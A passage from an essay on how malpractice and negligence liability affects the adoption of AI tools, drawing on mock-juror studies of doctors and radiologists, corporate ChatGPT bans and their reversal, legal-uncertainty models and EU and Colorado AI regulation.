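If jurors applied the current rule as Price and colleagues described it, a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice and gave the usual dose would score far better than one who accepted it. In 2020 the doctor who rejected it scored somewhat worse, and in the later samples the two scores were statistically equivalent. Giving the standard dose therefore provided none of the protection that makes avoidance worthwhile in the model. Jurors gave weight to both the usual practice and the AI's advice. If they had treated the advice as the new standard, they would have condemned the doctor for rejecting it.

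Overriding a tool that recommended standard care was the riskiest choice in every sample, though among German adults it did not score reliably lower than the choices involving nonstandard advice. The penalty for overriding standard advice may be shrinking, since the gap between the scores for accepting and overriding it fell among US adults from 1.9 points in 2020 to 0.7 in 2023.

In all these stories, the hospital already used the tool routinely. Neither experiment included a doctor who never consulted one, although in the model a doctor who fears liability protects herself by avoiding AI. Both teams say their results do not show whether hospitals should adopt AI in the first place.

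### The bleed that the AI caught

Radiologists face conflicts between their own judgment and an AI tool's more often than most doctors, because AI systems already flag suspected abnormalities on scans. In an experiment on such conflicts, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed (652 people) or a lung cancer (682 people). Participants answered one yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient (Xi and Shroff, 2025, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports the full results.

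The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, some of which also disclosed the AI's error rate. Where the AI had missed the abnormality too, some participants learned that its false omission rate was 1%, meaning that 1% of the scans it marks as clear contain an abnormality. Where the AI had detected the abnormality, some learned that its false discovery rate was 50%, meaning that half of its alarms are false.

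| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; error rate disclosed | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI caught it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI caught it; error rate disclosed | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who dismissed a correct alarm fared worse than one who had no AI. Having an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not clearly help, since the small differences from the version without AI could be chance. Disclosing the AI's error rates helped radiologists a good deal in the bleed case and less in the cancer case. The 50% figure probably mattered because a radiologist who dismisses an alarm from such a tool will often be right. More broadly, Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI gets everything right, and judge radiologists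 more kindly once they learn that it doesn't, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*.

In March 2026 the same group published a second experiment in *Nature Health*. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* tested whether it matters if the radiologist looks at the scan before seeing the AI's result. Participants read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. Of the 142 participants told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 told that the radiologist had looked once without the AI and again with it,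 74 (52.9%) did.

The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist without AI, a comparison also made in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). So reading the scan first without the AI roughly removed the penalty for disagreeing with it, even though the patient's injury was the same. A hospital can adopt this precaution without changing the tool, but it will take more of radiologists' time, and saving time is one reason to buy the tool.

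The easier way for doctors to avoid the penalty for wrongly disagreeing with AI is never to disagree with it. Grayson Baird, a co-author at Brown, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this incentive to lead to anxiety and follow-up tests for patients. If half of a tool's alarms are false (a 50% false discovery rate), a radiologist who defers to every alarm orders one needless follow-up for each necessary one. This would be a new form of assurance behavior. The study of military hospitals also found most of the defensive care in diagnostic tests.

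### The tugs without radios

If the penalty for disagreeing with an AI is high, a hospital might decide not to have one. Its lawyers would then have to consider whether the hospital could be liable for going without, as a tug owner was in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers. Most tug owners didn't supply them, but Judge Learned Hand held the owner responsible anyway. He wrote that an entire trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts, not the trade, decide what care requires.

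By that reasoning, it would be risky for a hospital to leave a good AI tool unused even if no other hospital had bought it. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, quotes a 2019 article in which Froomkin and others predict that malpractice law will require the use of machines in some kinds of diagnosis once the machines are demonstrably better than doctors.

Berz disagrees, writing about English law, where doctors have more protection than tug owners had. Under *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. The patient in that case was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug, and he lost because doctors at the time differed on whether to give one. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added that the accepted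 practice must have a logical basis, which leaves room for an argument like Hand's. Berz notes that English courts have examined a failure to use available diagnostic technology where even a small chance of serious harm made it illogical not to refer the patient.

Berz mainly argues that negligence depends on what a reasonable person could understand and act on in the circumstances, and that a tool's better average performance does not settle this. An average can hide systematic errors in patients from minority groups, and a doctor who cannot see why a tool reached its answer has little basis for judging whether it fits a particular patient. Berz would recognize a duty to use or rely on AI only where the hospital has validated and endorsed the tool and doctors have enough information about it in general and about each result. She adds that courts could draw conclusions against a party that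 failed to keep or disclose records within its control, so an opaque system should not make the defendant's case easier.

Under her test, a doctor's duty to use a tool begins when the hospital endorses it, so a hospital that fears liability can protect its doctors by endorsing nothing. The legal pressure to adopt would then have to fall on the hospital itself, as it fell on the tugs' owner. Hand's reasoning would apply most strongly to a tool that is cheap, reliable and easy to understand, like a radio receiver. A scanner program whose alarms are wrong half the time costs more than its license fee, because the hospital also has to pay someone to check every alarm.

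Tobia and colleagues note that American courts traditionally judged malpractice by what other doctors do, but some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would do. That gives juries more freedom to find that the whole profession has fallen behind. In the researchers' data, people's ratings of what was reasonable closely tracked their ratings of what most doctors would have done. The researchers expect the legal advantage of accepting AI advice to grow as more doctors use AI.

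### What doctors report

Surveys show that many doctors worry about lawsuits, but they provide less evidence about how much that worry affects doctors' use of AI. *Radiologist burnout*, a 2026 article, cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, the third most common. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving an AI system, and another 41% favored sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. These figures don't show whether anyone used AI differently as a result, and the Pennsylvania specialists' answers about defensive medicine are a reason to be cautious about what doctors report in surveys.

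*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with a tool that flags brain bleeds. About half (33) said they trusted the tool when it agreed with them, but only 2 trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, and 22 said the time spent on them outweighed the tool's benefits.

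These radiologists were using AI to confirm their own views, as Price and colleagues predicted. But the survey questions were about trust, not lawsuits, and doctors with no fear of being sued would respond the same way to a tool that produces many false alarms. Fear of liability may still affect these radiologists through their employers. Tacconelli and colleagues expect malpractice law to influence doctors mostly through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' demands, and hospitals also have to consider which costs their contracts with AI vendors leave them to pay.

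### From mock jurors to real verdicts

Courts have decided too few cases involving medical AI to show how real juries treat it. Most malpractice suits settle, and those that reach trial take years, so the researchers used invented cases. Mock verdicts are still relevant to settlements, because both sides bargain with a likely verdict in mind, but the experiments leave out much of what shapes a real verdict.

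Participants in these experiments read a short description alone and online, while real jurors hear days of testimony and deliberate together. In a trial, each side would also bring an expert, and the experts would disagree about whether a careful doctor follows such a tool. Bernstein's experiment presented the error rates as plain facts, but in court a patient's lawyer could ask how the tool performs on patients like this one, or why the hospital had bought a system whose alarms are wrong half the time. The results also come from three scenarios, involving a cancer drug, a brain bleed and a lung cancer. The cancer-drug experiments asked participants to rate reasonableness on a scale, which no court asks jurors to do.

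The more important limitation of these experiments is that they all begin after the patient has been harmed. Tobia and colleagues measured how likely a jury is to blame the doctor once a patient is hurt, and they distinguish this from how likely the patient is to be hurt, which they did not measure. A tool can make blame after an injury more likely while making injuries less common. In the bleed case, the share of participants siding with the patient rose from 56.3% to 72.9% when the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed the alert. Suppose patients remain as likely to sue over a missed bleed. Even in the worst case for the radiologist, where the AI flagged every bleed she still misses, she would expect to lose fewer lawsuits if the tool reduced her misses by more than 23%.

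## Why companies banned generative AI, and what happened to the bans

A company can decide whether its whole staff may use AI, whereas doctors mostly decide one patient at a time. In early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that drafts text and computer code on request, many large employers told their workers not to use it. The companies' own explanations only partly support the impression that fear of liability led to these bans.

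### The bans of 2023

Samsung's ban followed a leak. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data* (Gordon, 2023) cites Korean media reports from early April 2023 that one employee had uploaded confidential source code to ChatGPT for help with a faulty database, and another had uploaded an entire meeting to get minutes of it. OpenAI could use such submissions to train its models. On 1 May, Samsung banned generative AI tools in a memo to staff and said violations could lead to dismissal. It promised to build its own tools for translating and summarizing documents, and soon added that the ban was temporary.

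Samsung bears the loss from such a leak itself. No customer or stranger has a claim against a company for giving away its own code, so a different liability rule would not have changed the decision. The owner of a leaked secret may even lose more than society as a whole does, because competitors gain from learning it. Companies therefore have a reason other than lawsuits to guard secrets too tightly.

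A company that leaks information belonging to someone else can owe damages for breach of contract or fines under privacy law. Michael Weening, chief executive of the telecommunications company Calix, banned ChatGPT after reading about Samsung and worried about exposing customer contracts covered by confidentiality agreements, according to Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees*. Verizon feared losing control of customer data as well as source code.

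The banks gave more routine reasons. JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in late February 2023 as part of its standard controls on outside software, a person familiar with the decision told Bloomberg. Citigroup and Goldman Sachs also blocked it through automatic restrictions. Deutsche Bank said it wanted to prevent data leaks and was not judging the tool's usefulness.

Some of this routine comes from legal duties. US regulators had recently fined banks more than $2 billion for failing to monitor employees' use of unauthorized messaging apps such as WhatsApp. Banks then tightened compliance, and Fortune connects this to Bank of America's decision to put ChatGPT on its list of unauthorized apps. Compliance departments see a chatbot on an outside website as another channel they cannot monitor.

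Apple restricted ChatGPT and Copilot, a coding assistant from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, and cited leaks of confidential data. It was also reportedly developing its own AI tools, which makes its concern about secrecy hard to separate from rivalry, since a secret does more damage when a competitor has it than when a neutral supplier does. Amazon had similar worries but never imposed a ban. It warned employees against sharing confidential information after noticing ChatGPT answers that resembled internal data, and it steered engineers toward its own coding tool, CodeWhisperer.

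Fortune listed ten companies that had banned or blocked ChatGPT. None publicly cited the risk of a wrong answer harming a customer, the risk behind the case Air Canada lost. PwC Australia came closest. It let employees experiment with ChatGPT but told them not to use the output, and said it was looking into legal and security questions before allowing any business use. Legal exposure was probably the main reason at Bank of America and part of the reason at companies that held customers' data, but nothing in Samsung's explanation suggests it was a factor there.

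Companies' stated reasons for banning generative AI are imperfect evidence of whether they feared liability, since a company has little to gain from announcing that it fears lawsuits, and its lawyers' advice stays confidential. Surveys don't settle the question either. In Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024), 69% of respondents named threats to their organization's legal and intellectual property rights as a concern about generative AI, and 68% named disclosure of information to the public or competitors. But an organization can worry about threats to its own rights without worrying that it will have to pay someone else.

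### From 28% to 7%

Cisco, which sells networking and security equipment, regularly surveys privacy and security professionals about how their organizations handle data. In its 2024 report, 27% of 2,600 respondents said their organization had banned generative AI for the time being. Milder restrictions were more common. 63% reported limits on what data staff could enter, and 61% on which tools staff could use. According to Cisco's *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026), the share with bans was 28% in 2025 and 7% in 2026.

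The 2026 figure comes from a September 2025 survey of more than 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with privacy responsibilities, in 12 countries. That sample is nearly twice the size of earlier ones. Cisco warns that the larger sample could cause minor differences between years, but a fall of 21 percentage points is larger than that.

The wording of the chart is a bigger problem, because its label mentions both outright bans and limits on what staff may type into generative AI tools. The 28% can hardly be the share with either measure, since 63% had limits on data entry in the 2024 report, and it is very close to the earlier 27% for bans alone. If the 7% counts only organizations with both a ban and limits on data entry, the share with a ban could be somewhat higher. Cisco separately states that outright bans declined sharply, and suggests that companies found them hard to enforce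 and out of step with how people use AI. The survey figures don't test that explanation.

### Samsung changes course

Samsung's temporary restriction lasted about three years, and in that time the company encouraged employees to use Gauss, an AI system it had built. On 12 June 2026 its Device eXperience division, which makes consumer products, gave its employees access to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini Enterprise and Anthropic's Claude (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations*). Nine days later, OpenAI announced a much wider arrangement in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026). All Samsung Electronics employees in Korea, and the consumer division's staff worldwide, would get ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, and Codex, a coding agent.

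Better controls had addressed part of the original concern. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise includes data protection, access management and security controls that allow staff to use it within Samsung's security policies. But in 2023, the week before Samsung's first memo, OpenAI had already said it would exclude business subscribers' conversations from training by default, so the data terms alone can't explain a three-year delay.

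Samsung tested outside AI services with about 2,500 employees before choosing ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to *삼성전자, 12일부터 챗GPT·제미나이·클로드 도입...AX 본격화* (권, 2026). Offering several services kept the company from depending on a single supplier.

Samsung's chairman, Lee Jae-yong, called for faster adoption of AI, including outside services. The resulting plan would bring generative AI into eight core work processes at every Samsung affiliate, with a dedicated AI unit, training for executives and a security system, according to 고 (2026), in *이재용 "조직 DNA 바꿔야" 주문에···삼성, 모든 업무에 AI 심는다*. Roh Tae-moon, who heads the consumer division, presented the change as a way to make the business more competitive.

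Samsung's relationship with OpenAI had also changed. It signed a letter of intent with the company in October 2025 and has been working with it on supplying advanced memory chips (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*). Samsung was likely more comfortable with a supplier that was also its customer.

Neither Samsung nor OpenAI mentioned any change in the law in its explanation. Samsung ended the ban when it had a controlled way to use the tools and thought it was losing more without them than with them. This is consistent with a ban meant mainly to protect trade secrets.

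Some bans remain. Samsung's chip-making division had not set a date for allowing outside AI services when the consumer division allowed them, though it planned to do so soon. The agreement with OpenAI appears to include its employees in Korea. *Why shadow AI is probably happening in your company*, an undated report by the AI training company Section, found that 11% of companies still explicitly banned AI. It associates bans with industries that handle sensitive information, such as health care and finance. Patients and clients can sue over leaks, and regulators can impose fines, so liability may explain a larger share of the remaining bans than of the 2023 bans.

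### What employees do under a ban

Employees still have reasons to use AI after their company bans it. Their use of AI tools without the employer's approval is called shadow AI. In Section's survey, 43% of knowledge workers at companies that ban AI used it regularly. Nearly 6% used it every day, and another 17% used it at least once a week.

Secret use of AI can leave a company more exposed than permitted use would have. Only 23% of the shadow users in Section's survey had a paid tool, and free versions usually give weaker privacy protection. The employer has no record of what employees asked or what they did with the answers, and it cannot require a review of work it doesn't know about. It also remains liable for much of the harm, because an employer is usually still vicariously liable for careless work done by a method it forbade.

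In the example of the 1,000 customer requests, the deployer expected to pay double the AI's harm, so it would lose $8,000 with reviewed use and $40,000 with unreviewed use, and it banned the tool. If staff then use an equally good unapproved tool for more than one-fifth of the requests, the ban costs the deployer more than reviewed use would have, assuming staff would have used an approved tool instead if they had one. The threshold drops to about 13% if employees keep the time they save for themselves, because the deployer then pays for the harm and gets none of the savings.

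Section's 43% doesn't show that real bans pass this threshold, because it measures the share of employees who use AI, not the share of their work they use it for. Section's figures do suggest that bans have some effect. At companies with no stated position on AI, 64% of employees used it. If the two groups of companies are otherwise alike, a ban cuts the share of employees who use AI by about a third.

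Section advises companies to write policies and train their staff, and it sells both services. Cisco has a commercial interest too, but its 2024 survey points the same way, with 48% of respondents admitting that they had entered non-public company information into generative AI tools. The best-known figure from outside the industry comes from Project NANDA at MIT. *The ‘shadow AI economy’ is booming* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports the project's finding that employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. The project reviewed more than 300 public AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders, which is a small sample for a claim about companies in general. The gap between 90% and 40% also includes many companies that had no ban and had simply not bought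 a subscription.

### Projects that nobody announces

Companies announce bans, but a project that a manager drops or never proposes leaves little trace. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organizations abandon AI systems. They searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organization had abandoned a system. Legal or regulatory concerns contributed to 37 or 38 of them (the paper gives both numbers). They also surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects and 5 that they thought their organization should have abandoned. Legal concerns played a part in only 1 of these 17, a tool to support software engineers. Technical problems, such as poor data or a model that performed badly, played a part in 14.

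The repository probably overstates how often legal concerns end AI projects, and the survey probably understates it. The repository collects controversies, and 85% of its abandoned systems were already in use, so it overrepresents cases that had attracted lawyers. The survey is very small, and a lawyer's early objection may stop a project before the people who would have built it hear of it. The legal category also includes data protection, discrimination and copyright law, so it overstates the role of liability for harm. Not every abandoned project is a case of over-restriction. Concerns about bias or discrimination arose in 41 of the 91 public cases, and some of those systems may have done more harm than good.

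Employees can also leave a tool unused after their organization has bought it. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) reports interviews with 16 U.S. practitioners and researchers in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Participants mentioned lawsuits, lost licenses and damaged reputations, and several did not know who would be liable for an AI's mistake. One medical researcher said that a clinician with expensive malpractice insurance would not want an algorithm's instructions unless someone also took away the liability. A participant from the legal field said that a vendor may promise to compensate a law firm for a chatbot's errors, but the lawyer still answers to the client.

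Liability was one of four influences in these interviews, alongside professional background, opinions of the tool and effects on other people, and it didn't always decide whether people used AI. Participants said lawyers used AI to search case files, even though lawyers face serious consequences if software misses a key document. Doctors rarely used similar tools to search patient histories. Lawyers thought the tools made research much faster, while doctors doubted their value and safety. Only two interviewees were from law and six from medicine, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

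### Safer not to know

Liability most clearly discourages the use of a helpful tool when the tool finds hazards. *Safer not to know?* (Alexander, Smith and Ivanek, 2023) describes a farm considering buying a camera system to guide a weeding robot. The camera might also reveal animal feces among the crops, a sign of dangerous bacteria. Once the farm knows, it must pay to deal with the contamination or risk a negligence claim for ignoring it. Without the camera, the farm faces less liability because it lacks the information it needs to prevent the harm.

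Hand's formula shows why knowledge changes the duty. Suppose, with invented figures, that one field in 100 is contaminated, that selling its crop would cause $1 million of illness, and that discarding a field's crop costs $50,000. A farm that can't tell which field is contaminated expects $10,000 of harm per field, less than the cost of discarding the crop, so selling it is not negligent. Once the camera identifies the contaminated field, the expected harm from selling that field's crop is $1 million, and the farm has to discard it.

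If the camera costs $10,000, it prevents $1 million of harm for $60,000. But the farm pays the $60,000 and consumers get the benefit, so the farm is better off without the camera unless it also saves at least $60,000 on weeding.

A court could close this gap by treating the failure to buy the camera as the negligent act, as Hand did with the tugs that had no radios. The farm would then buy it if it saw more than a 6% chance of having to pay for the illness. Alexander and colleagues doubt that courts will go this far. They cite later work by Shavell showing that when courts find it hard to judge how much a company should have known, they fall back on what companies customarily know. As long as few farms have such cameras, the customary level stays low. Under strict liability, the farm would owe the same damages whether or not it knew.

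The evidence that companies behave this way is thin. Alexander and colleagues drew on interviews with 66 people, 45 of them affiliated with the AI research institute that funded the work, and only a few raised the problem. The interviews suggest that lawyers may sometimes advise clients who already meet legal standards not to adopt such tools, and that some companies, often larger ones, collect as much information as they can to protect their reputation. The researchers say that their data cannot show the net effect of these motives.

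They suggest that courts could presume a company fell below the standard of care if it didn't use an available predictive tool. Governments could also subsidize adoption, though a subsidy might never be large enough to offset the risk of a claim over a death. Another proposal is a temporary "on-ramp", during which companies could try out a tool with some leniency. In one version, the tool's predictions would have no legal value after an expiration date. That would make the camera safer to buy, but a farm could ignore a warning and wait for it to expire.

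## How unclear law leads to both excess caution and carelessness

Companies that use AI often can't work out what a court would expect of them. Negligence law requires reasonable care, but few rulings show how many of a chatbot's answers a careful company would read before customers see them. A company has to choose its checks anyway, and it learns whether they were enough only if someone sues.

Shavell assumed that courts judge care without error. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, Craswell and Calfee (1986) studied firms that know only roughly how much care a court will require. Such a firm has less reason to take precautions because it might escape liability without them, but more reason because each extra precaution lowers the chance that a court will find it at fault. It can end up too careless or too careful, depending on which effect is larger.

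### One deployer and three levels of review

Suppose the deployer with the 1,000 customer requests can choose no review, the standard review from the earlier example, or an exhaustive review in which two people read every answer. The last three columns show what the deployer expects to pay for review and damages combined under three kinds of law. The figures are again invented and in thousands of dollars.

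| Review | Cost of review | Harm to customers | Total for everyone | Clear duty to do standard review | Courts find fault in 100%, 80% and 10% of cases | Courts find fault in 20%, 10% and 0% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Standard | 8 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 16 | 9 |
| Exhaustive | 14 | 6 | 20 | 14 | 14.6 | 14 |

Standard review is best for everyone, because exhaustive review costs 6 more and prevents only 4 more in harm. If the duty is clear, the deployer does standard review and owes nothing.

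When courts are severe and unpredictable, the deployer reviews too much by switching to exhaustive review. These courts find fault in every case with no review, 80% of cases with standard review and 10% with exhaustive review, so exhaustive review costs the deployer 14.6 and standard review costs 16. Lenient and unpredictable courts find fault in 20% of cases with no review, 10% with standard review and none with exhaustive review. Doing nothing then costs the deployer 6, so it skips review altogether.

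Both effects are present in each case. Under the severe courts, moving from standard to exhaustive review cuts the deployer's expected damages by 7.4. Of this, 3.2 comes from preventing 4 of harm that the deployer had an 80% chance of paying for. The other 4.2 comes from lowering the chance of a finding of fault from 80% to 10% on the 6 of harm that still happens. This second part benefits only the deployer, since customers suffer the same harm and collect less often. Under the lenient courts, moving from no review to standard review prevents 20 of harm but lowers the deployer's expected damages by only 5, which is less than the review's cost of 8.

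Severe courts can also lead a deployer to ban a tool it would otherwise use carefully. The tool saves the deployer 20 before the cost of review, so the deployer still gains 5.4 by using it with exhaustive review, compared with 12 under the clear duty. If the tool saved only 14, the deployer would give it up, although under the clear duty the deployer would have gained 6 and everyone together 46.

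### The general result

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, models the firm's choice mathematically. Let r be how risky the firm's conduct is, B(r) what the firm gains from running that risk (mostly savings on precautions), L(r) the expected harm to others, and F(r) the chance that a court will find that much risk unreasonable. The firm chooses the r that maximizes B(r) − F(r)L(r), which amounts to minimizing the cost of care plus the expected liability, F(r)L(r).

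At the level of risk that is best for everyone, a little more risk benefits the firm exactly as much as it harms other people, so B′ = L′. A small increase in risk from that point changes the firm's payoff by (1 − F)L′ − F′L. The term (1 − F)L′ is the extra harm that the firm expects not to pay for. The term F′L is what the firm expects to lose because a court is slightly more likely to make it pay for all the harm. If the change in payoff is positive, the firm takes too much risk, and if it is negative, the firm is too careful.

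Calfee and Craswell showed that court errors can affect behavior even when they don't lean one way, contrary to what some earlier writers had thought. In their example, r is the probability of an accident, each accident does the same damage, and the possible legal standards lie symmetrically around the best level, r*. The firm is too careful if r*F′(r*) is greater than one-half, where F′ is the probability density of the possible standards. If those standards follow a bell curve, this requires r* to exceed about 1.25 standard deviations. Suppose the best error rate for an AI tool is 10%, and courts' views of an acceptable rate follow a bell curve centered on 10%. A deployer will be too careful if those views have a standard deviation below about 8 percentage points, and too careless if the standard deviation is larger.

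Firms tend to be overcautious when they are moderately unsure what a known standard requires, and careless when they are very unsure, including about whether any standard applies. Calfee and Craswell also found carelessness most likely where the best precautions would remove nearly all the risk, because a slight violation then exposes the firm to little liability. Dislike of risk pushes firms toward more care, as with a compliance officer who expects blame for a lawsuit but no credit for a useful tool.

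Much of the excess caution comes from a jump in damages. A firm that falls slightly short of the standard may have to pay for all the harm, including harm that would have happened even if it had complied. Calfee and Craswell showed that if the firm paid only for the harm its shortfall added, uncertainty would never make it too careful. Under the severe courts, a deployer that did standard review would mostly owe the 4 in harm that exhaustive review would have prevented. Its total cost would be below 12, so it would go back to standard review.

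Under the lenient courts, a deployer that does no review pays damages in one case out of five, and the traditional remedy is to multiply damages by five. That raises the cost of no review to 30 and the cost of standard review to 13. Exhaustive review costs 14, so the deployer does standard review. Under the severe courts, raising damages would make the excess caution worse, while cutting them by a quarter would restore standard review. A legislature that wants to change damages for AI harms therefore needs to know which kind of uncertainty companies face, and it may well guess wrong.

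Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty costs firms money when larger violations are more likely to attract enforcement, and that large corporations will therefore accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. The deployer facing severe courts would also accept such a trade, because a clear rule requiring exhaustive review would cost it 14, less than the 14.6 it pays when it has to guess what the law requires.

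### When the rules may soon change

The firm in Craswell and Calfee's model makes one choice and can't change it. A real company can also delay the choice, which is attractive if it expects the rules to change soon and can't recover what it spends in the meantime. Economists call the benefit of delaying the option value of waiting.

Suppose the deployer handles 1,000 requests a year and gains 12 a year from the tool with standard review. Setting up the review system costs 30, and there is an even chance that new rules will make it useless after one year and force the deployer to spend another 30. Over five years, starting now earns 60, minus 30 for setup and an expected 15 for replacement, which leaves 15. Waiting a year earns 48, minus 30 for setup, which leaves 18. The deployer therefore waits, even though starting now would also be profitable. Ignoring interest, it waits whenever the chance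 of a rule change times the money the change would waste exceeds a year's profit. But the year's delay costs everyone together 52, to save an expected 15.

The same reasoning can lead a company to postpone the checks instead of the tool. If courts are lenient, the deployer can use the tool without review for that year, gain 14 and put off the review system until the rules settle. Legislation that keeps changing may therefore delay useful tools at cautious companies and safeguards at bold ones.

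### Europe moves its deadlines

The EU AI Act has had both an unclear standard and a moving date. Its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers updated in October 2026, the European Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management for providers of AI systems, came out only in October 2026, and the others were still in preparation.

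In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. The Council and the Parliament reached agreement in May 2026, and the amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that missing standards had left companies unsure how to prove compliance. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) similarly states that delays in producing standards and setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than legislators expected. The law postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products by a year.

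For about half a year, a company preparing for August 2026 couldn't know whether it needed to. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were glad of the delay, though from August they still had to tell customers when they were dealing with a chatbot. The delay saved money for banks that had put off their preparations.

In the Council of the EU's announcement *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna said the change would provide "greater legal certainty". It fixes the dates, which helps companies plan, but it doesn't settle what they must do by then, since most of the standards are unfinished. Legislators who have moved a deadline once may also move it again. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the act itself demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic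 than real".

The new law also gives developers a reason to launch early. If a developer lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A developer that doubts its system would pass can avoid the new duties this way, but it then has a reason to avoid major improvements, which would bring the system under the full rules. Older designs may also be cheaper for deployers for years, because nobody has had to pay to test them against the act's requirements.

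### The liability directive that the EU withdrew

Alongside the AI Act, which works through fines, the Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive for people seeking compensation. They would still have had to prove fault, but the directive would have made this easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*, courts could have ordered AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presumed that the fault caused the harm.

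On 11 February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". That July, Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* that some lawmakers and member states had tried and failed to save it. The withdrawal became official in October 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* file. A revised Product Liability Directive is going ahead, but it mainly concerns the makers of products. Anyone suing a careless deployer depends on each member state's fault rules.

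When the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, accused the Commission of choosing "legal uncertainty", the law firm Wiggin reports. In Craswell and Calfee's model, the effect of uncertainty depends on its kind. When injured people can't get the evidence they need, even a careless company is likely to escape liability, so the withdrawal should have encouraged carelessness more than bans on AI. Companies that feared court orders to disclose information about their systems may also have lost a reason to be cautious.

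### Colorado rewrites its law before it starts

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI act in 2024 with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado rewrites its landmark AI law* (2026) reports that they couldn't agree on revisions in their regular 2025 session, and that in a special session they agreed only to delay the act until June 2026. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, naming Colorado's. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to strike down the act, and the federal government joined the suit, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. Polis signed a replacement less than seven weeks before the original act was due to take effect.

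The old act required impact assessments and risk-management programs. The new one requires neither, according to the comparison in Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Employers that had built such programs by the spring of 2026 had paid for something the state no longer required, while those that waited had spent less over the previous two years. Proskauer's *What Colorado AI Law's Major Rewrite Means for Employers* advised those who had been preparing to turn to the new act's requirements instead. The money they had spent was not necessarily all wasted, because an employer sued for discrimination could still show its program to a court as evidence of reasonable care.

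The replacement covers tools that "materially influence" decisions such as whom to hire, and the attorney general must issue rules explaining that phrase by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. An employer whose software ranks applicants but leaves the choice to a manager might not learn whether the act applies until shortly before then.

### Washington tries to override the states

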